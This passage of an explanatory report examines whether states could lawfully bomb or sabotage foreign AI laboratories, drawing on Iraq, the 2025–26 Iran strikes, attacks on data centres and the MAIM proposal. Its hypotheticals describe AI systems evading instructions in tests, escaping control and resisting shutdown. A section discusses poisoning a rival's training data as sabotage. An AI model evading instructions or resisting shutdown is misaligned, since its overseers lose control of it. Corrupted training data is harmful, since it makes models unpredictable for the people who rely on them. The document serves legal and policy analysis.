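2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council before acting and agrees to let an impartial body review the attack afterwards.
3. If the Council approves, the state may attack.
4. The reviewers then check whether supporters and opponents of the attack made accurate statements, and whether the attacker used proportionate force.
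5. States that turn out to have been wrong face penalties, whether they urged the attack or opposed it.
6. If the Council blocks the attack, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies, which applies its own checks before and after.

The penalties address a weakness in the present system, where a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action without being liable for the consequences. An attacker whose case fails might owe compensation. If the case succeeds, the states that stayed out might have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace.

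A powerful state could refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets in advance, as the 1981 agreements that ended the US-Iran hostage crisis required. It could also veto the review. To prevent this, they propose that the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the review and penalties as procedural. Nine of the Council's fifteen members can decide procedural matters, and no member can veto the decision.

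Article 51 of the UN Charter already requires states to report any use of force in self-defence. But the attacker writes the report, and the article sets no criteria for judging it and no consequences if it is false. Buchanan and Keohane would have outsiders judge it.

Their scheme also gives states a selfish reason to apply role reversal. *The Preventive Use of Force* points out that governments in the World Trade Organization hesitate to defend their own practices with arguments that others could later use to justify protectionism. Similarly, state A would hesitate to tell the Security Council that a lead in AI is a sufficient reason for bombing, because state B could use the same argument against state A.

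### An AI laboratory before the Security Council

Suppose A learns that B's largest laboratory is about to let its AI systems run their own research, and that the systems have been evading instructions in tests. A signs the contract, deposits a large sum and goes to the Security Council. It might present satellite pictures, records of chip purchases and electricity use, intercepted messages and stolen test results.

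The fifteen governments on the Council could understand the satellite pictures, but most of the engineers who could interpret the test results work for companies in A or B. Other developers could also learn how B's system works from an open hearing. A small panel of experts could examine the sensitive evidence in private, but everyone else would have to trust the panel.

Publicity would also warn B, which could hide its work or speed it up while diplomats argued. But the hearing might persuade B to stop, or to admit inspectors who could show that A was mistaken. Either would be better than a strike, and B could not make its case if A attacked in secret.

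What reviewers could establish afterwards would depend on what A had claimed. The table assumes that A has destroyed the data centre.

| What A claimed about B's project | Evidence before the strike | What reviewers could establish afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It had exceeded a limit on computing power | Satellite pictures, chip sales, electricity use | Probably whether this was true, from wreckage and business records |
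| AI systems were doing most of the research | Intercepted messages, informants | Perhaps, from interviews and any surviving logs |
| The developers were losing control | Stolen test results | Whether past tests had gone badly, but not whether the next system would have escaped |
| The owner meant to dominate other states | Speeches, plans, intelligence on leaders | What officials had said or planned, but seldom what they would have done |

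Reviewers could therefore judge whether A had told the truth about the present and drawn reasonable conclusions from it, but, as Luban warned, they could not learn whether it had been right about the future. In Iraq, reviewers would at least have known what to look for, since the Bush administration had said certain weapons existed.

If a copy of B's model survived, experts could study it in isolation, but the strike would not have removed the danger. The more thoroughly A destroyed the project, the less anyone could check, so a dishonest attacker would have a reason to leave nothing behind. The reviewers could discourage this by presuming that a strike was unjustified if the attacker had destroyed the evidence, but that would also penalise an honest government whose strike had worked as intended.

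These limits weaken the threat of a penalty. Suppose A would gain 40 by wrecking a harmless rival laboratory, but would lose 100 if the reviewers found against it. If the reviewers had an 80 per cent chance of recognising that the laboratory was harmless, the expected penalty would be 80, and A would hold back. If the chance were only 30 per cent, the expected penalty would be 30, and A would expect to gain by attacking.

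Penalties for states that wrongly block a strike would be harder still to apply. If the Council refused permission and no disaster followed, the states that blocked the strike would seem to have been right, though B might only have been lucky. If B's system escaped and killed millions of people, those states would clearly have been wrong, but compensation could hardly make up for the deaths, and in the worst case nobody would survive to receive it.

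### Has the target done anything wrong?

A moral problem would remain even if the reviewers were perfect. In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), the philosopher Steven Lee argued that a defender of preventive force must show how a state becomes morally liable to attack when others merely expect aggression from it, and that Buchanan and Keohane had not done so. A careful procedure may improve the evidence about what B will do, but it cannot by itself explain why B has lost its protection from attack.

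Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, compares this with criminal law, which punishes conspiracies and attempts only after someone has taken a step towards carrying out the crime. Similarly, he thinks a state may strike an enemy that has begun to attack but not one that is only likely to attack someday. Building a data centre would rarely count as beginning an attack.

Buchanan's later answer, as Banta reports it, is that the target may already be doing wrong by imposing a dire risk on others. This answer fits cases of possible loss of control fairly well. If B runs a system that might escape, people everywhere bear the risk now, whatever B intends. The answer doesn't justify striking a well-controlled project whose owner has threatened nobody. The same reasoning would also make A liable to attack if A ran a system similar to B's.

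Lee also doubts that extra procedures can rescue a permissive rule. He argues that a ban on striking first draws a bright line, whereas a rule with exceptions relies on controversial judgments that are prone to bias, even if an international body makes them. He is right that a committee would still have to make those judgments. But in the experiments on bias, the effects were strongest among people who knew which side they were on, and a panel from countries without frontier laboratories would be less clearly on either side.

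### After the attack

Banta tests the scheme by imagining that the United States had followed it in 2003. In his version, investigators confirm that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction and ties to terrorists, much of the world accepts the coalition as legitimate, and the United States agrees in advance to a review. He asks whether these changes would have prevented the disaster that followed the actual invasion, including an estimated half a million deaths, most of them from the war's aftermath.

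He concludes that they would not. By one rule of thumb, occupiers need about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, which in Iraq meant more than 500,000. The United States never had 200,000 there. Announcing the larger number beforehand would have looked like a plan for conquest, and nothing in the scheme would have prevented mistakes such as disbanding the Iraqi army. Banta thinks that even the worst likely outcome of waiting, in which terrorists used Iraqi weapons against the United States and a defensive war followed, would probably have killed fewer people than invading did.

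His argument concerns wars that overthrow a government. An attack on a data centre need not do that, but B could rebuild afterwards. To stop a determined state from rebuilding, A would have to keep attacking or replace its government, and nobody could occupy the United States or China. The more likely aftermath would be retaliation and lasting hostility. An impartial panel might later rule that A had acted properly, but B's military would respond before the panel ruled.

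Banta leaves room for an exception if the threat is close to apocalyptic, as many supporters of AI strikes believe it is. Even then, he would treat the war as a temporary exception to the ban, not as a kind of war the rules permit.

### Inviting a strike in advance

Buchanan and Keohane later grew sceptical of the coalition of democracies they had proposed as a fallback. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), they warned that democratic leaders answer to their own citizens and may undervalue foreigners' lives. They also expected China and Russia to reject a body that excluded them and bypassed their vetoes. One of the two scholars had attended discussions of a similar proposal in Shanghai and Beijing, where Chinese participants objected strongly. That proposal would have obliged its members not to use force against each other, so the states claiming a right to intervene would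 have been exempt from intervention.

Their alternative relies on consent. A fragile democracy could sign a contract authorising chosen states to intervene on its territory if, for example, soldiers overthrew the elected government. The Security Council could cancel the contract by a procedural vote, and a legitimate government could revoke it at any time. They insisted on clear triggers such as violence, and excluded a gradual slide towards authoritarian rule because observers would disagree about whether it was happening.

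A state could make a similar contract about AI, authorising certain countries to disable its data centres if its own authorities could no longer shut down a dangerous system. This would directly satisfy role reversal, since the government would be inviting action against itself. It would also answer much of Lee's objection, because others could act at the state's request even if it had done nothing wrong. Buchanan and Keohane give another reason that might appeal to a small country hosting foreign data centres, which is that a state that expects uninvited intervention can at least choose who intervenes.

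Consent works less well when the owner controls the system and the danger is to its rivals. A government on the verge of a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to revoke the contract. The contract could require long notice, but Buchanan and Keohane thought most states would see any limit on revocation as a violation of sovereignty. Even if officials lost control of the system, they might insist until it was too late that they could still manage it.

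### Failing to persuade friends

Dipert makes a more modest proposal that needs no new institution. If a government cannot persuade many like-minded states, preferably ones with their own intelligence services, he takes this as strong evidence that its case is too weak, whether in its facts or in the principle it wants to act on. He does not think a state needs the Security Council's approval, because the Council would have to apply the same moral principles as everyone else and could apply them badly.

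Allies' refusal to support a strike can be more informative than their approval. Suppose A's case for a strike has an even chance of being sound. A's allies would support a sound case 90 per cent of the time, but out of loyalty they would also support an unsound one 60 per cent of the time. If they approve, the chance that the case is sound rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. If they refuse, it falls to 20 per cent, and A should probably stop.

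Dipert applied the test leniently in 2003. He counted the opposition of Russia, France, Germany and Mexico as evidence against invading Iraq, but thought the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough. A determined government can usually get four other states to support it. American allies also share much of their intelligence with Washington and rely on American AI companies, so their agreement would count for less than that of more independent states. A stricter version would require A to persuade states that have no frontier laboratory and no close alliance with either side.

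Dipert also requires a government to have good reason to believe that its past judgments based on the same kinds of sources have usually been correct. Intelligence services have such a record for troop movements and missile sites. They have hardly any record of predicting whether a foreign AI system will escape control, so a government might fail Dipert's test for this reason alone.

### Would a great power submit its own laboratories?

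The United States and China can each veto Security Council action. *The Preventive Use of Force* quotes the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit" because it stops the Council from acting when great powers are in sharp conflict. A proposal to strike an American or Chinese laboratory is the kind of case the veto is meant to block. Treating the later review as procedural would not remove the veto over the strike itself. The great powers also claimed in 1945 that they could veto the decision on whether a matter is procedural, so they would have to give up that claim before the review could be treated that way.

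The United States and China have both rejected outside judgments on less important matters. The United States withdrew from a case Nicaragua brought against it at the International Court of Justice, and in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the ruling. China refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the result in 2016. Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought whom Banta cites, argues that a body able to bind such states would have to be close to a world sovereign.

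Buchanan expects strong states to submit anyway because they need credibility and allies. *The Preventive Use of Force* notes that other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying more than 80 per cent of the cost of the Iraq war, which it had not approved. This is a good reason to seek approval for an expensive invasion, but a weak reason to seek it for a cyberattack that a state can carry out cheaply and deny afterwards.

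As possible targets, the same states might see more value in the scheme. If American leaders believed that China would otherwise strike without warning, they might welcome a procedure that gave them notice, a hearing and a chance of compensation. According to Banta, the philosopher Henry Shue thinks such a system could do much to relieve the mutual fear of surprise attack. But the United States would have to let foreigners examine the most valuable technology in the country, and a government that felt protected by its nuclear weapons might refuse.

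The state that is behind would find it easier to agree to inspections, since it would see inside the leader's laboratories and could expect fewer complaints about its own. The leader might accept inspectors if they entered both countries' laboratories on the same terms and before anyone had proposed a strike. The inspectors could then report a dangerous project while its government still had time to shut it down.

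## Would the rule weaken the general ban on force and spread beyond AI?

If state A bombed state B's laboratory without the Security Council's approval, it would probably publish a legal defence to attract allies and keep them from calling it an aggressor. Other governments would then have to accept the defence, protest or keep quiet. Their choice would matter even to countries with no AI industry, because many of these rely on the general ban on force for protection against neighbours whose complaints are unrelated to AI.

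### How a customary rule changes

The ban comes from Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and from customary international law. Amending the Charter requires the agreement of two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Customary law consists of what states generally do because they believe the law requires or allows it, and it can change without a vote. A state breaks the existing rule and claims a right to do so, and other states copy it, accept the claim, protest or say nothing. If enough of them go along with the claim for long enough, lawyers conclude that the rule has changed.

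Lawyers also read treaties in light of how the parties later apply them, so a new practice could change what the Charter means without changing its words. That would be difficult here, because most lawyers regard at least the core of the ban as a peremptory norm, which states can replace only with another peremptory norm.

Whether a strike weakens the ban depends partly on the reasons the state gives for it. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state which breaks a rule but justifies its action by a recognised exception confirms the rule. If A claimed that B was about to launch an AI-guided attack, it would leave the ban as it was, even if the claim were a lie. A would be proposing new law if it claimed instead that any state may bomb a laboratory that is dangerous enough.

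### Why one state's permission becomes everyone's

The United Nations High-level Panel considered such a proposal in 2004 and warned that allowing one state to act preventively would allow all of them to. It also fairly presented the argument that some dangers, such as a terrorist with a nuclear bomb, may be too great to leave until they are imminent, and that acting early may do less harm, for instance by destroying a reactor before it can spread radioactive fallout.

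Even so, the panel left such threats to the Security Council. If the Council refused to authorize force, there would "by definition" be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, because the threat was not imminent. The state could also ask the Council again later. The panel thought that letting each state decide alone was too risky in a world full of perceived threats.

States are legally equal, so a permission in customary law belongs to every state in the relevant position. A therefore could not claim the permission for itself or other named states alone, which is also the restriction Hare wanted A to accept in its own reasoning. In practice, only states strong enough to carry out a strike could use the permission, but these include Russia, China, India, Pakistan and many regional powers. Weak states would be unable to use it and would have more neighbours who could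 use it against them.

The panel's remark about time is less convincing for AI because it depends on a state still being able to act until an attack is imminent. Once a dangerous system is trained, its owner could copy it to many places. The last chance to stop it might therefore come before training ends, months before it does any harm, and containment would be of little use to a government in that position.

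Daalder (2007), in *Beyond Preemption*, adds that the Council often fails to act. It did nothing during the genocide in Rwanda, and it would not take up North Korea's breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the country had tested a nuclear device. The panel admitted the Council's poor record but wanted states to reform the Council rather than bypass it. The panel also held that the Council may authorise force against a distant danger whenever the Council finds a threat to peace. The law therefore already allows a preventive strike on an AI project if the Council approves it.

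### The doctrine of 2002 and its imitators

When the Bush administration published its doctrine of preventive force in September 2002, critics warned that Russia, India, Pakistan and others could claim a similar right across their own borders, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Plan Likely to Further Isolate U.S.* (2002). A year later, according to Daalder, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the General Assembly that the doctrine could lead to "a proliferation of the unilateral and lawless use of force."

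Several governments made similar claims. Daalder quotes British, French, Russian and Japanese leaders, and Deeks's *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015) cites a later Russian threat. A blog post, *Internationally Sanctioned Preventive War* (2004), quotes Australian prime minister John Howard.

| Government | What it claimed | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2002 | Possible preemptive action against an explicit and confirmed threat | Potential aggressors, especially terrorist networks |
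| Russia, 2003–04 | A right to strike first, and measures to stop threats long before they emerge | Terrorists abroad, including Chechen rebels said to be in Georgia |
| Britain, 2004 | A duty and a right to prevent threats from materialising | Terrorists and states illegally acquiring weapons of mass destruction |
| Australia, by 2004 | Action to stop a terrorist attack if there was no alternative | Terrorists planning to attack Australia |
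| Japan, about 2006 | A possible right to hit missile bases if nothing else would stop an attack | North Korea |
| Russia, 2012 | Readiness to use "pre-emptive force" | Missile-defence sites in Poland |

Howard and the Japanese politician Shinzo Abe were describing an attack they expected and could not stop any other way. If that attack was imminent, many lawyers would already have accepted their claims. Tony Blair and the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, went further and spoke of acting before a threat had developed.

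It is also unclear how many of these leaders were following the United States. The French government published its white paper days before the American strategy appeared, so it cannot have copied that document, though Bush had announced the main idea in speeches earlier that year. All of these governments had seen the September 2001 attacks and drawn their own conclusions. History News Network's *The Coming Age of Preventive War* argues that no single country is to blame, because technology and social change wore down the old restraints. It also lists Ethiopia's invasion of Somalia, which had Western assent, among the signs of a new age.

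Russia provides the best evidence of imitation, because its president explained his reasoning. The blog post *Fruits of the Bush Doctrine* (2003) quotes a report from the same year in which Vladimir Putin said that if the preventive use of force continued to develop in international practice, Russia reserved the right to act "in an analogous manner". The Russian news agency ITAR-Tass later wrote that Russia had begun discussing preventive strikes because Washington regularly used them. Putin may have wanted strikes for other reasons and cited the American example because it was convenient, but such an example still helps a government defend its actions at the United Nations.

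In *The emerging consensus for preventive war*, Dombrowski and Payne (2006) found it "somewhat startling" that numerous states and international organisations seemed to support revising the rules on force, given how many had opposed the doctrine of preventive war and the invasion of Iraq. Many agreed that the risk of a calamitous surprise attack might justify preventive strikes on terrorists or their state sponsors. Dombrowski and Payne concluded that a new norm "may" be under construction, although states still disagreed about who should decide and who should act.

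That disagreement matters for the strike rule, because its self-judging form lets the attacker do both. Daalder's account of three years of workshops with officials and scholars from most parts of the world describes a similar disagreement. Participants widely accepted force against terrorists, even preemptively, but could not agree on force against weapons programmes. Most of those from outside the United States insisted that only the Security Council could authorise force, except in self-defence. Some Chinese participants said that Beijing would probably have supported limited strikes on Iraq in 2003, on the scale of the American and British bombing of 1998.

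Few of the claims led to strikes. Japan did not bomb North Korea, and Russia did not bomb the sites in Poland. Such claims can deter an enemy or reassure voters, and they commit a government to very little. Still, they show that leaders thought the argument was worth making, and leaders can cite them later. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Putin invoked Article 51 of the Charter, and he later called the invasion a preemptive response to aggression. Nobody can tell whether he would have acted differently if the United States had never published its doctrine.

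In 2005, an essay in The American Interest predicted that the failure in Iraq would make consensus for another preventive war almost impossible. It may have been right about consensus, but two years later Israel bombed a facility near al-Kibar in Syria that the CIA identified as a nearly complete nuclear reactor.

Hardly any government criticised the attack, although Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak had caused an outcry. Deeks considers several explanations. Iraq had built its reactor openly and admitted international inspectors, whereas Syria had built its own secretly with North Korean help, and the CIA released a persuasive video about the Syrian site. She thinks these differences do not fully explain the silence, and that states may have begun to tolerate early strikes on such weapons programmes. But she warns that one case cannot prove a change in the law. This case is especially weak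 evidence because Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018, so for more than ten years it gave other states no legal claim to accept or reject.

### The war on Iran

Israel and the United States spoke much more openly about their bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel told the Security Council by letter that it had used the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) described the American bombing of three facilities as collective self-defence and called the elimination of Iran's nuclear programme a vital American interest. These letters are the closest precedents for a strike on a foreign AI project, because the strikes mainly targeted a technical programme and were meant to stop it before it succeeded.

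The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, counts almost 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, which killed Iran's Supreme Leader and much of its military command. This time the United States relied more on past events. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) called the attack "the latest stage" of a conflict already under way, and cited the 1979 embassy hostage-taking, bombings of American forces, and over 100 attacks by Iran and its allied militias between 2021 and 2024. It also mentioned Iran's growing missile production and its nuclear programme.

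The State Department developed the argument in a statement of 21 April, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). It said the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence", because a state in a continuing armed conflict need not show before each new operation that another attack is about to happen. In its view, the ceasefire after the bombing of June 2025 had only paused the conflict. A critic in Just Security headed a discussion of this theory with "Oceania had always been at war with Eastasia", a line from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

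The International Court's reasoning implies that this defence harms the ban less than an open claim to preventive war would, because the United States argued that it was acting in ordinary self-defence. But in a footnote the State Department also defended early strikes in general, arguing that the last effective chance to protect a population from a nuclear attack by a "rogue regime" comes before the regime obtains the weapon. A government could make the same argument for striking before a regime obtains superintelligence.

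The argument that a conflict is already under way would be harder to use against an AI laboratory, because the United States and China have no record of attacks on each other comparable to Iran's missile strikes on Israel. But either state could describe the other's cyberattacks as one long conflict, and then it would no longer need to show that the laboratory posed an imminent threat.

In Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026), Marc Weller rejects the claim of self-defence. Iran was making concessions in talks and was still five to ten years from having missiles that could reach the United States. By President Trump's own account, the 2025 bombing had set Iran's nuclear programme back by several years. Weller concludes that the attack was a preventive war, which Israel and the United States had planned for months while Iran's forces were still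 relatively easy to destroy. L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran* reports that Iran's ambassador told the Security Council that the idea of a "preventive attack" was legally, morally and politically unfounded.

### How other states responded

Canada and Australia supported the attack on Iran within hours. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from their prime ministers, backing the United States in "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon". In these statements, neither prime minister claimed that the attack was lawful, but both treated prevention as a good enough reason for it. Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that they had not taken part.

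*The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, Just Security, 2026) collects further responses to the attack on Iran. Germany's chancellor thought classifying the attack under international law would achieve little. The Dutch foreign minister called international law one framework among others. Belgium's foreign minister admitted the operation did not comply with the rules but considered it justified for global security. Spain and Italy rejected its legality, France criticised it, and China and Russia condemned it. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation.

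Few statements accepted a legal right to attack, and only those would directly help to change the law. The Belgian minister's position supports the old rule, since he applied it before excusing the breach. Silence is harder to interpret because it may mean agreement, fear of American tariffs or dislike of the Iranian government. *Active, Articulated Silence* (Sedehi, 2026), an essay on the European Union's response, begins with José Ortega y Gasset's remark that silence is part of speech. Weller wants governments to say when conduct is unlawful, because otherwise the attack becomes a precedent that others can follow elsewhere.

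Many of the same governments quickly invoked the ban when Iran hit its neighbours. On 11 March the Security Council voted thirteen to none, with China and Russia abstaining, to demand that Iran stop attacking seven Arab states. 136 countries co-sponsored the resolution, according to *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Khachatryan points out that the resolution did not mention the attack of 28 February. These governments had not abandoned the ban, but they were applying it to Iran and not to the United States.

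Shany and Cohen see two older ideas returning. One is that an attack can be illegal but legitimate, as many people judged NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo in 1999. The other is a right of self-preservation, which governments in the nineteenth century used to defend preventive strikes and interventions in neighbouring states. They worry that states would abuse such a right, but they think the Security Council's paralysis pushes threatened states towards it. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply in Just Security, objects that the ban still serves the interests of the overwhelming majority of the UN's 193 members, and that many of them said so during the war.

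### Attacks on data centres

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's sites in March were the first known military attacks on large commercial data centres. The drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaged a third in Bahrain, possibly by accident. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that by September Amazon had given up on restoring data that existed only at two of the sites. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

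That same month, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's data centres. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating cities. Ukraine then hit a data centre that Russia's largest bank was building. The Yandex sites housed supercomputers with American chips that Russia cannot easily replace, so the attacks will probably set back Russian AI. But Russia is years behind the leaders, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects little effect on the global AI race.

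These attacks show that some governments now regard data centres as ordinary targets, but none was a preventive strike on AI development. They came during wars that had started for other reasons, and neither Iran nor Ukraine claimed to be stopping a dangerous model. Military planners who have seen such attacks may find a strike on an AI laboratory easier to imagine, but would still need a different legal argument to carry one out in peacetime.

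The law of war would not supply that argument. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that, even in wartime, an attacker may hit a data centre only if the site contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, through its current or planned use, and if destroying it offers a definite rather than speculative military advantage. When in doubt, the attacker should treat the site as civilian. Iranian state television claimed that Iran had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker must establish that role before attacking.

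In a war, a laboratory could be a lawful target if it ran models for its country's armed forces, but probably not if it alarmed foreigners only because its next system might escape control. The strike rule would therefore allow peacetime strikes on laboratories that the law might protect during a war.

### Sabotage below the threshold of force

A state that didn't want to weaken the ban could try sabotage that does not count as force. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American specialists in military law, examine whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI research by poisoning its data, which means slipping corrupted examples into the material used to train a model.

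Corn and Jensen argue that the United States could not use force in self-defence to stop China's development of AI, because it is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack. In most cases the research does not unlawfully interfere in American affairs either, so the United States could not retaliate on that ground. But they think data poisoning would probably not reach the threshold of force. They know of no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, much as no rule forbids espionage. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet attack on Iran was a use of force, but no state has officially said so.

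Below that threshold, states must still respect the rule against intervention. Corn and Jensen explain that an operation breaks this rule if it coerces another state on matters that are its own business. They argue that corrupting data is not necessarily coercive, but it may become so if the saboteur means to dictate what China does or to deprive China of a choice that is its own to make.

This is a problem for MAIM. A state that threatens to sabotage any bid for dominance is trying to dictate a rival's research policy, which looks much more coercive than secretly corrupting some data. The more effective the threat is as a deterrent, the harder it is to argue that it falls short of intervention. Secret sabotage avoids some of this difficulty, but it cannot deter a government that does not know about it.

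Corn and Jensen had an American operation in mind, but under the same analysis China could poison an American company's data, and the United States could not respond with force. A corrupted model might also behave unpredictably, so an operation meant to make AI safer could make it less safe.

Sabotage of this kind would spare the ban in one respect, because a state that secretly poisons data claims no new right to use force that other states could approve. But Corn and Jensen's argument covers only operations that cause no physical damage, and a determined government could recover from many of those. If the saboteur then wrecked a power plant or burned out the chips, it would be much closer to using force. The MAIM proposal predicts that attacks will escalate when milder ones fail, so a state that relied on it would have to decide in advance whether it was prepared to use force.

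### Replacing the AI project with something else

Replacing "AI project" in the strike rule with another kind of research is one way to test whether the rule would spread. Pathogen research can produce viruses more dangerous than those in nature. Code-breaking research might defeat the encryption that protects bank transfers and military orders. Climate engineering would cool the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

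| Reason for striking an AI project | Pathogen research | Code-breaking research | Climate engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident could harm the whole world | Carries over, since a virus could escape | Mostly fails, since the harm comes from deliberate use | Carries over in part, since rainfall could change far away |
| The owner could dominate its rivals | Weak, since a virus is hard to aim | Carries over, since the owner could read rivals' secrets | Weak, though control of the climate would give some leverage |
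| The last chance to act comes before any harm | Carries over, since nobody can recall a virus | Carries over, since rivals might never notice the breach | Mostly fails, since the effects build up slowly |
| Outsiders cannot see how far the work has gone | Carries over, since the laboratory may look ordinary | Carries over, since the work needs little special equipment | Fails at full scale, since satellites would see the particles |

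Outside AI, the reasons for the rule apply best to pathogen research, and governments have already made accusations of this kind. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because officials believed it was making an ingredient of nerve gas. Sudan replied that the factory made medicines, and American officials later disagreed about the evidence. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused it of developing biological weapons in US-funded laboratories. UN officials said they knew of no such programme. If the strike rule had covered pathogen research, Russia could have presented its accusation as a legal ground for attack, and outsiders would have struggled to disprove it before an attack.

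Fear of domination could justify strikes on different targets. If a lead that could cancel a rival's deterrent justifies a strike, a breakthrough in code-breaking or a good missile shield might justify one too. Russia's threat against the Polish missile-defence sites shows how readily a government can object to a system that destroys incoming missiles, though Deeks notes that the Russian statements did not specify what kind of threat would have triggered a strike. The MAIM proposal cites a missile shield as one reason to fear superintelligence, so a state that accepted its reasoning would find it hard to explain why only a shield designed by AI could justify an attack.

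Climate engineering is the weakest substitute for AI, because it would leave time for diplomacy. But a country whose harvests failed after another country began spraying would have a stronger complaint than one that merely feared a rival's laboratory. It would already be suffering harm and could blame a specific country, although it might struggle to prove the connection.

A strike might also make each of these dangers worse. Bombing a laboratory could release its viruses, and abruptly ending a large climate-engineering programme could quickly bring back years of suppressed warming. Code-breakers could take their results elsewhere. Governments might hold back from striking for these reasons, but they could still use the legal argument, including to threaten a strike.

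### Is AI special enough for a narrow exception?

A supporter of the strike rule can reply that no other technology combines the dangers of superintelligent AI. Such a system could improve itself, spread around the world in hours and resist attempts to shut it down, and its builders might not understand it. An exception for AI that required all of these features would leave out missile shields and most code-breaking. On this view, the substitution test shows only that careless drafting could make the exception too broad.

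Deeks reports similar arguments about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The British international lawyer Christopher Greenwood thinks a state can reasonably regard an attack with such weapons as imminent even in circumstances where a conventional attack would not count as imminent, because the harm would be extreme and the population would have no protection once the attack began. If that is right, the law already takes the scale and speed of a danger into account. Self-preservation would be an even stronger argument, since a government that expects human extinction can hardly be expected to put a legal rule above survival.

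This reply is somewhat persuasive, because customary law can contain narrow rules. States became more willing to accept force against terrorists without accepting it against every weapons programme. But states would have to agree on the narrow version and then apply it narrowly. If each state could decide for itself whether the exception applied, a government could claim that an ordinary data centre housed an uncontrollable system. A detailed definition would give critics a standard for judging the attack, though probably only after it had happened.

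A government that calls its own action a special case cannot stop others from citing it later. In 1998 Germany's foreign minister told parliament that NATO's decision to threaten force over Kosovo must not become a precedent. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Putin cited Kosovo anyway, although he relied more on its secession from Serbia than on the bombing.

A treaty in which members consent to action against their own data centres could keep the exception narrow more reliably than customary law, because it would not permit strikes on countries that had not joined. The Security Council could also authorise action in a single case. The 2004 panel did not think its warning about precedents applied to the Council, because a state acting under a resolution has no general permission to use force. Customary law has the fewest safeguards, but it is the only route open to a state that cannot get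 its rival's consent or the Council's authorisation.

### Does the ban survive its violations?

Lawyers were already arguing half a century ago about how much abuse the ban could survive. In *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), the American international lawyer Thomas Franck declared it dead. He argued that its drafters had expected open invasions and great powers that would keep the peace together. In his view, the Cold War had instead deadlocked the Security Council, states were fighting through rebels and proxies, and nuclear weapons had made it seem absurd to wait to be attacked. Governments had also stretched the exceptions for self-defence and regional action far enough to justify almost anything they wanted to do.

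Franck also studied how states borrow such excuses from one another. In a 1971 book, he and Edward Weisband compared the American defence of the 1965 intervention in the Dominican Republic with the Soviet defence of the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Each superpower claimed that its region could protect itself against a hostile ideology. Franck and Weisband thought the United States had helped supply the argument the Soviet Union used.

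Louis Henkin of Columbia University replied to Franck in 1971 that the ban was not dead. He argued that Franck had examined the ban's failures but left out the wars it had prevented. States that used force still denied breaking the rule, which they would have had little reason to do if it were dead. Henkin also wanted to keep the exceptions narrow. Deeks lists him among the scholars who hold that a state may defend itself only after an armed attack has occurred, partly because they fear replacing a clear rule with a vague one.

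Nobody can count the wars that the ban has prevented, so the dispute can't be settled conclusively. Henkin's argument about excuses fits much of what happened in 2026. The United States wrote letters to the Security Council and avoided claiming a simple right of prevention, and 136 countries co-sponsored a resolution against Iran's attacks. But the United States also stretched the idea of a continuing conflict a long way, and its allies objected little, which Franck could cite in support of his view.

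Khachatryan is more pessimistic than Henkin. He thinks international law can survive being broken, but not if the states that invoke it redefine self-defence to cover any grievance. By July, he writes, the United States and Iran were each answering the other's breaches of a truce with new attacks, as though breaking an agreement were the same as an armed attack.

If A bombs B's laboratory, admitting that it broke the rule would therefore be the most honest course and would also do the ban less damage than claiming a right to bomb. Belgium's foreign minister showed in March that a government can call an attack unlawful and still excuse it. But if governments routinely excuse attacks by their friends, the ban will give weak states little protection even if its wording stays the same.
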